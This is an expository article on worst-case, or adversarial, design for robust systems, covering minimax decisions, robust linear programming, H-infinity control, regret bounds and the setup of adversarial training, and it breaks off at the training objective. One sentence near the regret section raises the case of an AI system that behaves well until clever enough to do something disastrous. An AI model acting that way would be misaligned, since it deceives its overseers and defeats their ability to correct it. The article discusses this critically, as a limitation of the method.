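# Worst-case (adversarial) design as a way to make machine learning systems robust

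## Average-case and worst-case objectives

Worst-case design is a way of building systems that must work under conditions their designers cannot fully foresee. The designer specifies a set of conditions the system may meet, then chooses the design that does best under the most damaging of them. The more common approach is to estimate how likely each condition is and choose the design that does best on average. Statisticians, economists and engineers have used worst-case reasoning for decades. In machine learning it is usually called "adversarial", because a convenient way to find the most damaging condition is to imagine an opponent looking for it. Part of its appeal is that a designer may find it easier to say what could happen than how often it will.

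### Training on the average

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A classifier, for instance, takes a photograph of a road sign as a grid of pixel values and returns a label such as "stop". Engineers train the model using a loss function, which gives a number near zero for a confident right answer and a larger number for a worse one. The expected loss is the average loss over all the inputs the model could receive, weighted by their probability.

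Engineers cannot calculate the expected loss directly because they do not know every future input and its probability. Instead, they collect labelled examples and adjust the parameters until the average loss on those examples is low. This is called empirical risk minimisation, where "risk" is the statistical term for expected loss. It assumes that the training examples and the later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024, *Machine Learning Robustness*). If they are, the average loss on the sample is a reasonable estimate of the expected loss.

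Training and test data often come from different distributions, a problem called distribution shift. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) give the ordinary example of a model trained on images from one camera and run on pictures from another. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention road signs photographed where it rarely snows, and then the same signs in a snowstorm. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes the problem formally. The developer has samples from a training distribution but cares about the expected loss under a different test distribution. The mix of classes may change (more stop signs than before), or the appearance of a class may change (the same stop signs, under snow).

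A low average error can also hide poor accuracy on groups that are present in the training data. In the Waterbirds benchmark, most waterbirds are pictured against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can score well by relying on the background. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) reports that accuracy on the worst group of pictures was only 57.3% after ordinary training, but rose to 85.8% when the training data was rebalanced using the true group labels. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the training objective rather than the difficulty of the pictures.

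Testing on held-out examples can miss such failures, because the test score is also an average. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes software agents at the AI company DeepMind that had learned to navigate three-dimensional mazes and matched human performance on average. When the researchers searched for mazes that would defeat the agents, they found surprisingly simple ones in which the agents never reached the goal. Random sampling had almost never turned up such mazes.

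### The worst-case objective

The worst-case alternative begins with an uncertainty set, which is the stated set of conditions a design must withstand. It may be a short list of weather types or an infinite collection of slightly altered photographs. Where it consists of changes to a single input, researchers call it the perturbation set. Write θ for the parameters of a design, c for a condition, L(θ, c) for the loss of that design under that condition, P for a probability distribution over conditions and U for the uncertainty set. The two objectives are then:

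- **Average-case:** min over θ of E[ L(θ, c) ], with c drawn from P
- **Worst-case:** min over θ of max[ L(θ, c) ], with c anywhere in U

E is the expected value. Using the first line requires assigning a probability to every condition, given by P, while using the second requires only deciding which conditions count, given by U.

The adversary is whatever picks the worst c in the second line. Sometimes it is a real person, such as a criminal who rewrites malware until a detector passes it as harmless. Very often it is only a mathematical device. QuantEcon's *Robustness*, a lecture from an online course in computational economics, introduces an "imaginary malevolent player" and then tells readers not to think the decision-maker is paranoid. The decision-maker uses the imaginary player to compute a bound. If a design loses at most 10 under the most damaging condition in the set, it loses at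 most 10 under all the others, whether or not anyone intends harm.

A fuller description of a real attacker is called a threat model. It specifies what the attacker can change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and may only be able to query it. NIST calls the white-box assumption very strong and recommends it mainly for testing systems against worst-case adversaries.

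The set of permitted attacks should contain only changes that leave the right answer the same. Otherwise, the objective penalises a model for being correct. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out that someone could paint a yield symbol over a stop sign, in which case the model should answer "yield". For malware, the equivalent constraint is that the altered program must still run and do its damage. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats a precise statement of the permitted attacks as the first step towards any guarantee.

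### Three designs and four kinds of weather

An example with invented numbers shows how the two objectives can favor different systems. A carmaker must choose between three sign-reading systems. The table shows how many signs per hundred each system misses in each kind of weather. The first average assumes 70% clear weather, 15% rain, 10% fog and 5% snow. The second assumes 68% clear weather and 7% snow, with rain and fog unchanged.

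| Design | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow | Average, 5% snow | Average, 7% snow | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 10 | 40 | **4.3** | 5.1 | 40 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 7 | 19 | 4.5 | **4.8** | 19 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 8.2 | 8.2 | **10** |

Design A has the best average under the first forecast, but design B does under the second. B overtakes A when the probability of snow passes about 5.9%, and few weather records could establish whether the probability over the whole life of a car is above or below that figure. Design C has the best worst case under any forecast, because a design's worst figure does not depend on the probabilities.

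In exchange for that stability, design C misses eight times as many signs as A in clear weather, and nearly twice as many on the first average. If extra snow displaces clear weather, C also has the best average only when snow makes up more than 31% of driving conditions. C would be an odd choice for a carmaker that sells only where snow is rare, such as in Sicily.

The worst-case choice also depends on which conditions are listed. Without snow in the table, the worst figures are 10 for A, 7 for B and 9 for C, so the worst-case choice is B. A worst-case objective doesn't require the carmaker to estimate how often it snows, but the carmaker must still decide whether to include snow.

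### Wald's rule

The rule that selects design C comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. It chooses the decision whose worst outcome is best, and is called minimax when outcomes are measured as losses and maximin when they are measured as payoffs. Freeman (2008), in *Abraham Wald*, an encyclopedia entry by a former student, dates Wald's principle of minimising the maximum risk to a 1939 paper and notes a disagreement over how much of it came from John von Neumann's 1928 work on games.

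Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, compared the two objectives for a statistician who knows only that the data come from some distribution in a given class. If the statistician also knows how probable each distribution in the class is, it makes sense to minimise the average risk. Wald thought that these probabilities were usually unknown and sometimes did not exist, and that minimising the maximum risk seemed reasonable in those cases. He compared the problem to a game in which Nature chooses the distribution and the statistician chooses the decision rule. He acknowledged that Nature has no wish to hurt anyone, but held that a statistician who does not know Nature's choice might reasonably behave "as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk".

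Wald also showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax decision is the best average-case decision for one particular distribution. This is the *least favourable* distribution, the one under which the best available decision does worst. In the table, it puts all its weight on snow, and design C is the best choice if it always snows. One can read this as a criticism of the minimax rule, since anyone who follows it acts as though they believed a very pessimistic forecast. Wald would presumably reply that an experimenter can want protection against the worst case without believing the forecast.

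### Worst case over what?

The phrase "worst case" covers at least four different problems, and writers do not always say which they mean.

When the worst case is over inputs, the adversary alters each input separately, within that input's own perturbation set. The designer then usually averages the resulting worst-case losses over the data. A model can therefore do well on this objective and still get some inputs wrong.

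Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a stated family. The adversary makes a single choice for the whole population, such as a snowier year or a different mix of customers, and need not change any individual input.

A worst case can be taken over models of the world, meaning the rules that determine how one state leads to the next. QuantEcon considers a decision-maker who has one approximate model of the economy and fears that a different model near it is the true one. The adversary picks the model and is penalized for choosing one far from the approximate model. A decision rule designed this way does somewhat worse if the approximate model is right, but holds up better as that model's error grows. Control engineers face much the same problem with machines whose physics they know only roughly.

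When the worst case is taken over an opponent's moves, the adversary acts repeatedly and responds to what the system has just done, as in chess. The problem definition must therefore include the order of play and what each side can see. A fixed list of bad positions cannot replace the opponent, because an opponent can steer the game towards a bad position.

Robustness in one of these senses does not guarantee robustness in the others. A sign classifier that withstands every tiny change to a photograph's pixels may still fail in snow, because snow changes many pixels by large amounts.

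### Adversarial examples

Worst-case thinking entered deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, through a discovery about the first of these problems. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They succeeded with every image they tried on every network they studied, and the changes were hard or impossible to see. An adversarial example usually means an input that someone has altered in this way, so that it looks natural but the model gets it wrong. Random changes of similar size had no comparable effect. On one small network for reading handwritten digits, tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) caused an error on every image, while random noise of 0.1 caused none. Goodfellow,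 Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An attacker can nudge each of a picture's thousands of pixels in whichever direction increases the error, so the tiny effects add up, whereas the effects of random nudges mostly cancel out. The study of attacks on learned classifiers was by then about ten years old; *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces it to work by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004. The new finding was that networks with excellent average scores had failures of this kind close to practically every input.

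### What a guarantee covers

The goal of worst-case design is a guarantee, a statement that is true for every element of a set. For the sign readers, it has the form "for every c in U, L(θ, c) is at most 10". A single counterexample refutes it, but if U is infinite, no number of passed tests can establish it. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out that a test that finds n failures shows that there are at least n, while anyone who cares about security wants to know that there are at most n. Establishing that upper bound requires a proof.

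A proof still holds only for the set of cases it covers. The same three authors imagine a defender who proves that no change below a certain size per pixel can alter a classifier's answer. An attacker may then find another kind of change that exceeds this limit but leaves the sign perfectly readable to a person. Design C's limit of ten missed signs likewise applies only to four kinds of weather, which do not include hail.

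Many proofs about classifiers show only that the label stays constant throughout a region around an input, not that the label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, which passes this check at every point but is useless. They add that an attacker may already have altered the input at the centre of the region, in which case the proof certifies the wrong answer.

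## Why the worst case can be easier to specify than real variation

An engineer can prepare an autopilot for turbulence by building a statistical model of how the air moves, or she can assume a limit on how hard the air pushes and look for the worst outcome within that limit. In *Machine learning in the wild*, an interview with Beyer (2015), Ben Recht, who studies optimisation and machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, called the second approach "much easier". He explained that control engineers have good physical models of how air lifts a wing but do not extend them to every gust. Instead, they treat turbulence as a black box and design a controller that keeps the plane up as long as the turbulence is not too extreme.

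The general argument behind the example has four premises:

1. A probability model needs far more information than a set of bounds.
2. A wrong probability model can mislead its user badly.
3. Designers can often compute the worst case over a well-chosen set.
4. Protection against that worst case often costs little.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematical optimisation and control engineering, which took up the question well before deep learning did.

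### How much a probability model has to contain

Tedrake's robotics course notes, *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* (2024), apply the turbulence example to drones. An engineer may be able to show that a drone will not crash as long as gusts stay below 35 miles per hour. She would need more information to calculate the probability of a crash: a distribution over gusts, including how the wind at one moment depends on the wind just before.

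In *Robust Optimization*, a standard textbook, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) grant that the probabilistic approach looks less cautious than worst-case design, but only if three conditions hold. The uncertain data must really be random. The designer must be able to identify the distribution, or at least a narrow family that contains it. And the user must be willing to accept a guarantee that holds only with a certain probability.

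Treating an uncertain number as random is doubtful when the number is something like the yield of one particular machine. The yield has a fixed true value, which somebody measured imperfectly. The engineer may know how readings scatter around a true value, but the design problem requires knowing how true values scatter around this reading. A Bayesian statistician would derive the second from the first by adding a prior distribution over true values, but the engineer would then have to justify that prior as well.

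A distribution quickly becomes harder to identify as the number of uncertain quantities grows. Bounding seven measurement errors takes fourteen numbers, a lowest and a highest value for each, while a joint distribution that divides each range into ten bins has ten million cells to fill. Designers avoid this by assuming a simple shape. If the errors are independent and every value in each range is equally likely, the same fourteen numbers define the whole distribution. The bounds still require a weaker assumption. They are right if every error stays within its limits, whereas the distribution is also wrong if the errors are related, for example because one badly calibrated instrument produced all seven readings and pushed them in the same direction.

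Ben-Tal and colleagues compare a lottery with a pension fund when discussing whether users should accept a probabilistic guarantee. Someone who plays the lottery every week for decades can read a probability as a rough forecast of how often she will win, but she retires only once. This is probably their weakest point, since people sensibly use probabilities for one-off decisions such as whether to have an operation.

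Good statistics are still worth using. Ben-Tal and colleagues accept that all three conditions can hold for a call centre, which handles thousands of similar calls a day, and they regard the probabilistic and worst-case approaches as complementary. Recht warned Beyer against relying on worst-case analysis alone. If someone adds up twenty numbers, each either 1 or −1, the largest possible sum is 20. If coin flips decide the signs, most of the numbers cancel out and the sum is usually between about −5 and 5. It reaches 20 about once in a million tries. Recht and his colleagues exploited this kind of cancellation in Hogwild, a way of training a model on several processors that update the same parameters without waiting for one another. A strict worst-case designer would have rejected the method, because in the worst case the resulting errors would make training worse. In practice the errors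 are random enough that training speeds up dramatically.

### A plan that fails when its data change by 0.1%

The same textbook contains a striking example of a precise model that misleads. It concerns linear programming, in which a solver chooses values for many variables so as to minimise a linear cost while satisfying linear constraints. Companies use it to plan production and transport. PILOT4, a problem from a public test library called NETLIB, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387. In the optimal solution, eight of the variables in that sum are not zero:

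| Variable | Coefficient | Value in the solution | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 826 | −15.79081 | 255.6 | −4,036 |
| 827 | −8.598819 | 6,240.5 | −53,661 |
| 828 | −1.88789 | 3,624.6 | −6,843 |
| 829 | −1.362417 | 18.2 | −25 |
| 849 | −0.031883 | 174,397.0 | −5,560 |
| 870 | −1.712592 | 14,250.0 | −24,404 |
| 871 | −0.401597 | 25,910.0 | −10,405 |
| 880 | 1 | 104,958.3 | +104,958 |

The products add up to 23.387, so the solution satisfies the constraint with no margin. But a coefficient such as −15.79081 presumably describes a machine or a forecast, and nobody knows such quantities to seven digits. Ben-Tal and colleagues assume that these coefficients are accurate to 0.1% and treat only the coefficient 1 as exact.

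Write *a<sub>j</sub>* for the coefficients, *x<sub>j</sub>* for the variables and *b* for the right-hand side. The nominal constraint, which takes the data at face value, is Σ *a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>* ≥ *b*. If each uncertain coefficient is off by a fraction ξ<sub>j</sub> of its value, the left side changes by Σ ξ<sub>j</sub>*a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*, where each ξ<sub>j</sub> lies between −0.001 and 0.001. An adversary who wants to break the constraint pushes every ξ<sub>j</sub> to its limit, with the sign that makes its term negative. Each uncertain term then loses 0.001 |*a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*|. The constraint therefore holds for all permitted errors exactly when

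Σ *a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>* − 0.001 Σ |*a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*| ≥ *b*,

where the second sum covers only the uncertain terms. This is the *robust counterpart* of the original constraint. In the solution above, the sizes of the seven uncertain terms add up to about 104,935. The left side can therefore fall short by 104.9, or roughly 450% of the 23.4 it is supposed to reach. The trouble is that 23.4 is a small difference between two numbers above 100,000, so a tiny relative error in either is enough to swamp it.

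The worst case assumes that all seven errors push toward violating the constraint, which may seem too pessimistic. Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore also drew the errors at random a thousand times, independently and uniformly within the same 0.1%. The constraint failed in half of the draws, and in 18% of them it fell short by more than 150% of the right-hand side. They report an average violation of 125%, which fits the failing draws alone; over all draws the average is about 63%. The worst-case violation was several times larger than the typical one, but both calculations show that the plan is unreliable.

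PILOT4 is an extreme case but not an isolated one. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski checked 90 NETLIB problems. They treated a coefficient as exact if it belonged to an equality or was a simple fraction, and as uncertain otherwise (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, *Robust optimization*, 2002). They solved each problem with a commercial solver, then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In six of those the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%. The other 77 solutions had no violation above 50%, so the ordinary method was good enough for most of the library, at least at that level of error. The rule for identifying uncertain coefficients is also a guess based on how the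 numbers look.

### When the worst case is easy to compute

The adversary's best move in PILOT4 was easy to find because the left side is linear in the errors. To remove the absolute values from the robust counterpart, a designer replaces each |*x<sub>j</sub>*| with a new variable *y<sub>j</sub>* and adds the constraint −*y<sub>j</sub>* ≤ *x<sub>j</sub>* ≤ *y<sub>j</sub>*. The result is a slightly larger linear programme that the same solver can handle.

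Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove more generally that if linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, the robust version of a linear programme is again a linear programme, even though it must satisfy infinitely many constraints, one for each possible error. The proof uses duality, a standard result that pairs every linear minimisation with a maximisation that has the same optimal value. A constraint holds under the worst error if and only if the paired problem has a point that certifies it. So the solver can search for the plan and the certificate together, without listing the errors.

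The usual probabilistic alternative requires the constraints to hold with a probability of, say, 99.9%. Ben-Tal and colleagues say that for most distributions it is hard even to check whether a given plan meets this requirement. The set of acceptable plans is also often not convex, meaning that a plan midway between two acceptable ones may be unacceptable, which makes the best plan much harder to find.

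The advantage can disappear in more complicated problems. For constraints that involve the lengths of vectors or certain properties of matrices, the robust counterpart is in general intractable even when the uncertainty set is a simple polytope (a many-dimensional shape with flat faces). The same textbook reports that in these problems good approximations to the probabilistic version are easier to build and solve than good approximations to the worst-case version, the opposite of linear programmes. Whether the worst case is easier to compute depends on the combination of problem and uncertainty set. Neural networks are far from linear, so the linear theory does not guarantee that the worst input to one is easy to find.

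### The price, and sets that are too cautious

In every NETLIB problem, protecting the solution against 0.1% errors made the objective value less than 1% worse than the nominal optimum, which surprised Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. One likely explanation is that a large linear programme has many solutions almost as good as the best one, and some of these do not depend on very large terms cancelling out.

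Protecting against a larger set of possible errors worsens the objective more. When Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, allowed PILOT4's uncertain coefficients to be wrong by up to 2%, full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%. That loss is no longer negligible, though it may still be worth accepting if the plan would otherwise fail.

Full protection of this kind dates to 1973, when A. L. Soyster formulated robust linear programming. His formulation lets every coefficient take its most damaging value at the same time. The uncertainty set is a box, and the design must withstand the box's worst corner. The usual objection is that this is too cautious, because independent errors almost never all take their worst values at once.

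Ben-Tal and Nemirovski replace the box with an ellipsoid, which leaves out the corners. The designer subtracts Ω times the standard deviation of the constraint's left side, where Ω is a safety factor, instead of adding up the possible losses from all the errors. If the errors are Gaussian, the constraint then fails with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2), which is about one in a million for Ω = 5.24. They recommend this only where there are strong reasons to think the errors are random and very large ones are rare.

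They compare the sets on the design of an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses how much to amplify each ring so that the antenna's response is between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as small as possible in others. The table gives the largest response in the unwanted directions, so lower is better. The ranges come from 100 random draws of errors in the amplification. Both robust designs assume errors of up to 0.1%.

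| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust, box | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

On paper, the ellipsoid design is almost four times worse than the nominal one, and the box design is six times worse. These ratios are a misleading measure of the performance lost to robustness, because the nominal figure of 0.018 assumes that every amplifier is set perfectly, which nobody can do. With errors of up to 0.1%, the nominal antenna's largest response in the unwanted directions was at least 97 in every draw. The design calls for a response of no more than 1 even in the wanted directions.

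Ellipsoids lead to nonlinear problems, which take more work to solve, especially if some variables must be whole numbers. Bertsimas and Sim proposed a set that keeps everything linear. Suppose a constraint of the form Σ *a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>* ≤ *b* has *n* uncertain coefficients, and coefficient *j* can be off by at most *d<sub>j</sub>*. The designer picks a budget Γ between 0 and *n*, and the adversary may change at most Γ of the coefficients. For whole-number budgets, the constraint becomes

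Σ *a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>* + max over sets *S* of Γ coefficients of [ Σ<sub>j in S</sub> *d<sub>j</sub>*|*x<sub>j</sub>*| ] ≤ *b*.

A budget of 0 gives the nominal problem, and a budget of *n* gives Soyster's. The designer again uses duality to replace the inner maximum, this time with Γ*z* + Σ *p<sub>j</sub>*, where *z* and the *p<sub>j</sub>* are new nonnegative variables that satisfy *z* + *p<sub>j</sub>* ≥ *d<sub>j</sub>*|*x<sub>j</sub>*|.

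If no more than Γ coefficients change, the constraint is certain to hold. If more change, it still holds with high probability, provided that the errors are independent and symmetric around zero. The chance of a violation is then at most exp(−Γ²/2*n*). Bertsimas and Sim also derive a tighter bound, under which a constraint with 200 uncertain coefficients needs a budget of only about 34 to keep that chance below 1%, and one with 2,000 needs 105. The budget grows roughly with the square root of *n* because independent errors partly cancel, as in Recht's coin flips.

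"The Price of Robustness" applies worst-case design to a knapsack problem, in which someone chooses from 200 items to get the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item's weight could be off by up to 10%. Ignoring the errors gave a value of 5,592, and protecting against the largest error in every weight at once reduced it by 5.5%. A budget of 36.8, which protects against the equivalent of 36.8 weights being off by the full 10% at once, reduced it by only 1.54%, and the chance of exceeding the weight limit was at most 0.57%.

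The budget helped much less on PILOT4, where no constraint has more than 29 uncertain coefficients. With errors of up to 2%, full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%. Lowering the guaranteed protection until the bound on the chance of violation was 2.3% reduced that loss only to 6.90%. The table of products above suggests that a few large terms cause most of the shortfall, and that there are too few of them for their errors to cancel reliably. With errors of 0.1%, changing the coefficient of variable 827 alone opens a shortfall of 53.7, more than twice the right-hand side.

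### Controllers for random noise and for the worst disturbance

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design, the standard average-case method in control engineering, makes strong assumptions. The machine's state, such as its position and speed, follows linear equations that the engineer knows exactly, and Gaussian noise of known strength disturbs both the machine and its sensors. The goal is to minimise the expected value of a weighted sum of the squared deviations from the target and the squared control effort. Under these assumptions, the best controller has two parts that the engineer can design separately. A Kalman filter estimates the state from the noisy measurements, and a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) multiplies that estimate by fixed numbers, called gains, to produce the control signal.

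When the sensors report the whole state perfectly, the regulator needs no filter and tolerates large errors in the model. MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) give the classic result that the system remains stable even if a motor responds with half its modelled strength, or with many times that strength. Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) shows by counterexample that the full LQG controller, which includes a filter, has no guaranteed margin for such errors.

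Doyle's example has two state variables, one control signal and one sensor. Suppose the motor's true strength is *m* times its modelled strength, so *m* = 1 means the model is right. As the engineer penalises deviations more heavily and assumes stronger noise, the largest *m* at which the system stays stable falls towards 1. At one extreme setting, a motor one part in a million stronger than modelled makes the system unstable, and even the mildest settings fail if the motor is 6.25% too strong.

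In that example the noise model may be perfectly accurate. The mistake is in the motor's strength, which the designer treated as certain, and a controller that minimises expected cost under the noise is not protected against an error that the model gives zero probability. Engineers can often recover much of the lost margin by designing the filter for far more noise at the motor than they believe is there. They are then using the noise model to make the controller more cautious rather than to describe the machine.

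Models learned from data can have a similar problem. In *The driver and the engineer*, Bernat, Chen and colleagues estimated a simple two-variable system from simulated data, designed the optimal controller as if the estimate were exact, and compared the cost predicted by the estimated model with the true cost. When the system was nearly impossible to control, many controllers based on little data were unstable, and most of those had predicted costs below the lowest cost any controller could achieve. With little data, the controllers that seemed best were the worst, presumably because the largest errors in the model also made control look easiest.

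H-infinity control replaces the noise distribution with an adversary. Tedrake writes the problem as

min over *u*, max over *w* of ∫ ( *x*ᵀ*Qx* + *u*ᵀ*Ru* − γ²*w*ᵀ*w* ) d*t*.

Here *x* is the deviation from the target, *u* is the control signal, *w* is the disturbance, and the matrices *Q* and *R* set the weights in the cost. The adversary may choose any disturbance at any moment, but loses γ² for each unit of its squared size. If the designer can solve the problem for some γ, and the system starts on target, the cost never exceeds γ² times the total squared disturbance, whatever form the disturbance takes. The solution comes from the same kind of equation as the ordinary regulator's, with one extra term for the adversary. The designer lowers γ until the equation no longer has a suitable solution, because at that point the adversary gains from disturbances of unlimited size.

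In the simplest case, a single number *x* changes at the rate *u* + *w*, where *u* is the control and *w* is the disturbance, and the running cost is *x*² + *u*². The ordinary regulator sets *u* = −*x*. The H-infinity controller sets *u* = −*kx*, with *k* = 1/√(1 − 1/γ²). At γ = 1.25, *k* is 5/3, so the controller reacts more strongly to every deviation. The highest possible ratio of cost to squared disturbance falls from 2 to 1.36, while the average cost under ordinary random noise rises by 13%. No controller can achieve a γ of 1 or less. As γ becomes very large, the penalty on the adversary's disturbances grows and the controller approaches the ordinary regulator.

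This approach can also cover errors in the model of the machine. A motor that is 5% stronger than modelled adds an extra push, which the engineer can treat as a disturbance that depends on the control signal. If the system responds weakly enough to every disturbance, the effect of the extra push dies away instead of growing.

Tedrake reports the standard criticism that H-infinity control prepares for disturbances that may never occur and so may be needlessly conservative. It is also difficult to learn. Recht now puts less weight on the ease of the worst case than he did in 2015. In his course blog post *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), he says that building in robustness requires extra computation and adds conceptual difficulty, and that robust control "is not easy and is seldom taught". Specifying "gusts up to 35 miles per hour" takes less knowledge than specifying a distribution of gusts,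 but finding a controller that withstands all such gusts may take more mathematics.

### The set is also a model

Someone has to choose the limit of 35 miles per hour, and the choice can matter a lot. In *Structured Uncertainties* (2026), another post from the same course, Recht considers a machine with several feedback loops, such as an espresso maker that controls both temperature and pressure. The designer wants to know how wrong the model can be before the system becomes unstable. In his numerical example, if the error multiplies every loop by the same factor, the system tolerates errors up to size 2. If an error in one loop can also leak into another, it tolerates errors only up to 0.004. The answers differ by a factor of 500, even though the machine and the controller are the same. To choose between them, the engineer has to know enough about how the espresso maker works to tell whether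 temperature errors affect pressure.

So bounds can at best reduce the modelling a designer has to do. For the coefficients in PILOT4, "accurate to 0.1%" is a reasonable guess that someone could check. For photographs, it is much harder to say which changes the set should include.

Statisticians sometimes make a related complaint that advertising a method's guarantee partly means advertising its assumptions, since every guarantee is a theorem that follows from assumptions. The basic guarantees of robust optimisation, for example, cover only the stated set. Ben-Tal and colleagues describe an extension in which the constraints may fail outside the set, but by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance from it. This makes the loss of protection at the edge of the set less abrupt, but the designer must now choose the multiple.

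Guarantees are still useful despite this complaint, because knowing the conditions under which a method works is better than not knowing them, and some conditions are easier to check than others. An engineer can compare a gust limit with the strongest wind on record much more easily than they can check the probability of a stronger gust.

### Guarantees relative to the best adviser

Some guarantees need no assumptions about how the data arise. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, gives an example in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. A gambler who knows nothing about horses hears other people's tips before each race. Her *regret* is her average loss minus that of the tipster who did best in hindsight. She can guarantee that her regret becomes small, even if there are a billion tipsters and an adversary fixes the races.

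In a standard method, the gambler starts by giving each of the *n* tipsters a weight of 1. Before every race, she divides her stake among the tips in proportion to the weights. Afterwards she multiplies each tipster's weight by e<sup>−ηℓ</sup>, where ℓ is that tipster's loss on a scale from 0 to 1 and η is a small constant. Tipsters with frequent losses soon have almost no influence.

The guarantee comes from tracking the total weight. Whenever the gambler loses, the total shrinks by a predictable amount. But it can't fall below the weight of the best tipster, which is e<sup>−ηL</sup> if that tipster's total loss is *L*. Together, these facts imply that however the races are decided, the gambler's total loss after *T* races is at most *L* + (ln *n*)/η + η*T*/8. With the best choice of η, her average regret is at most √(ln *n* / 2*T*). For a billion tipsters, that is about 0.10 after 1,000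 races and 0.03 after 10,000.

However, the gambler is only guaranteed to do almost as well as the best tipster, so if every tipster is hopeless, she may be too. Adding more tipsters does not solve this. Suppose she includes one for every possible sequence of *T* yes-or-no predictions, so that one of them is certain to be perfect. Then *n* is 2<sup>T</sup>, and the bound on her regret stays at 0.59 however long she plays, which is worse than tossing a coin. She therefore still has to make modelling assumptions when she chooses the tipsters. Steinhardt explicitly assumes that at least one predictor in the class is good, and in return promises to do almost as well as that predictor.

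Average regret over many rounds can also be low even if one round is terrible. In a reply to the essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how such an algorithm would handle an AI system that behaves well until it is clever enough to do something disastrous. Low average regret before the disaster would be little reassurance, and the proof assumes that the loss from any single round is at most 1.

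Control engineers have also adopted regret, partly to address the complaint about excessive caution. Liu and Seiler (2023), in *Robust Regret Optimal Control*, compare a controller with an ideal one that knows the entire disturbance in advance. A controller therefore doesn't count as a failure merely for doing badly in a storm too severe for even the ideal controller to handle. They show that a controller keeps its regret within a given level despite model errors exactly when it satisfies a version of the H-infinity condition, so engineers can design it with existing methods.

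### Finding the best worst case and reaching an acceptable one

Cryptography is perhaps the most successful example of worst-case thinking. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, describes the reasoning in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. When cryptographers design a way to send private messages, they assume that an eavesdropper reads everything, even though they know that usually nobody is listening. This assumption is simple, and it is useful whether or not they find a method that works. Any method that works under it also works in every milder situation, and if they can't find one, they learn that privacy depends on keeping eavesdroppers off the line.

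The second possibility exposes a gap in the argument from simplicity. It may be easy to find the design with the best worst case and still impossible to find one whose worst case is good enough. Take any design θ and any distribution over conditions in the set U. An average can never exceed a maximum, so

E[ *L*(θ, *c*) ] ≤ max over *c* in U of *L*(θ, *c*).

Every design that keeps its worst loss below some limit therefore keeps its average loss below the same limit, but the reverse is not always true. The worst-case test is harder to pass, and there may be no design that passes it. Suppose the carmaker choosing between the three sign-reading systems will accept no more than five missed signs per hundred. On the first forecast, designs A and B pass on average, with 4.3 and 4.5. None of the three passes in the worst weather, where even the best, design C, misses ten. The carmaker could pick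 C without a weather forecast and with almost no arithmetic, but C misses too many signs for the carmaker to sell it.

If the set of possible conditions is too large, finding the design with the best worst case becomes trivial. When gusts can be of any strength, every autopilot crashes in the worst case, so all autopilots are equally optimal. Similarly, in machine learning, if the correct labels of future inputs may have nothing to do with the training examples, no learning method is guaranteed to beat guessing. A design can also sometimes get an excellent worst case by giving up on the task, as an aircraft would if it avoided turbulence by never leaving the hangar. Recht told Beyer that the most robust system is the one that does nothing.

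Designers usually respond by taking the worst case over one part of the problem and relying on data for the rest. An autopilot designer uses a tested physical model of the wing and assumes the worst case only for the gusts. Someone training an image classifier can likewise average over a large collection of photographs and take the worst case only over small changes to each one.

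## How adversarial training sets up and solves a worst-case objective

For image classifiers, this compromise is called adversarial training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained networks on altered pictures in 2014, but Aleksander Madry and four colleagues at MIT gave the method its standard form. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, they stated the objective first and then treated attacks and defences as attempts to solve different parts of it.

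### The objective

The objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

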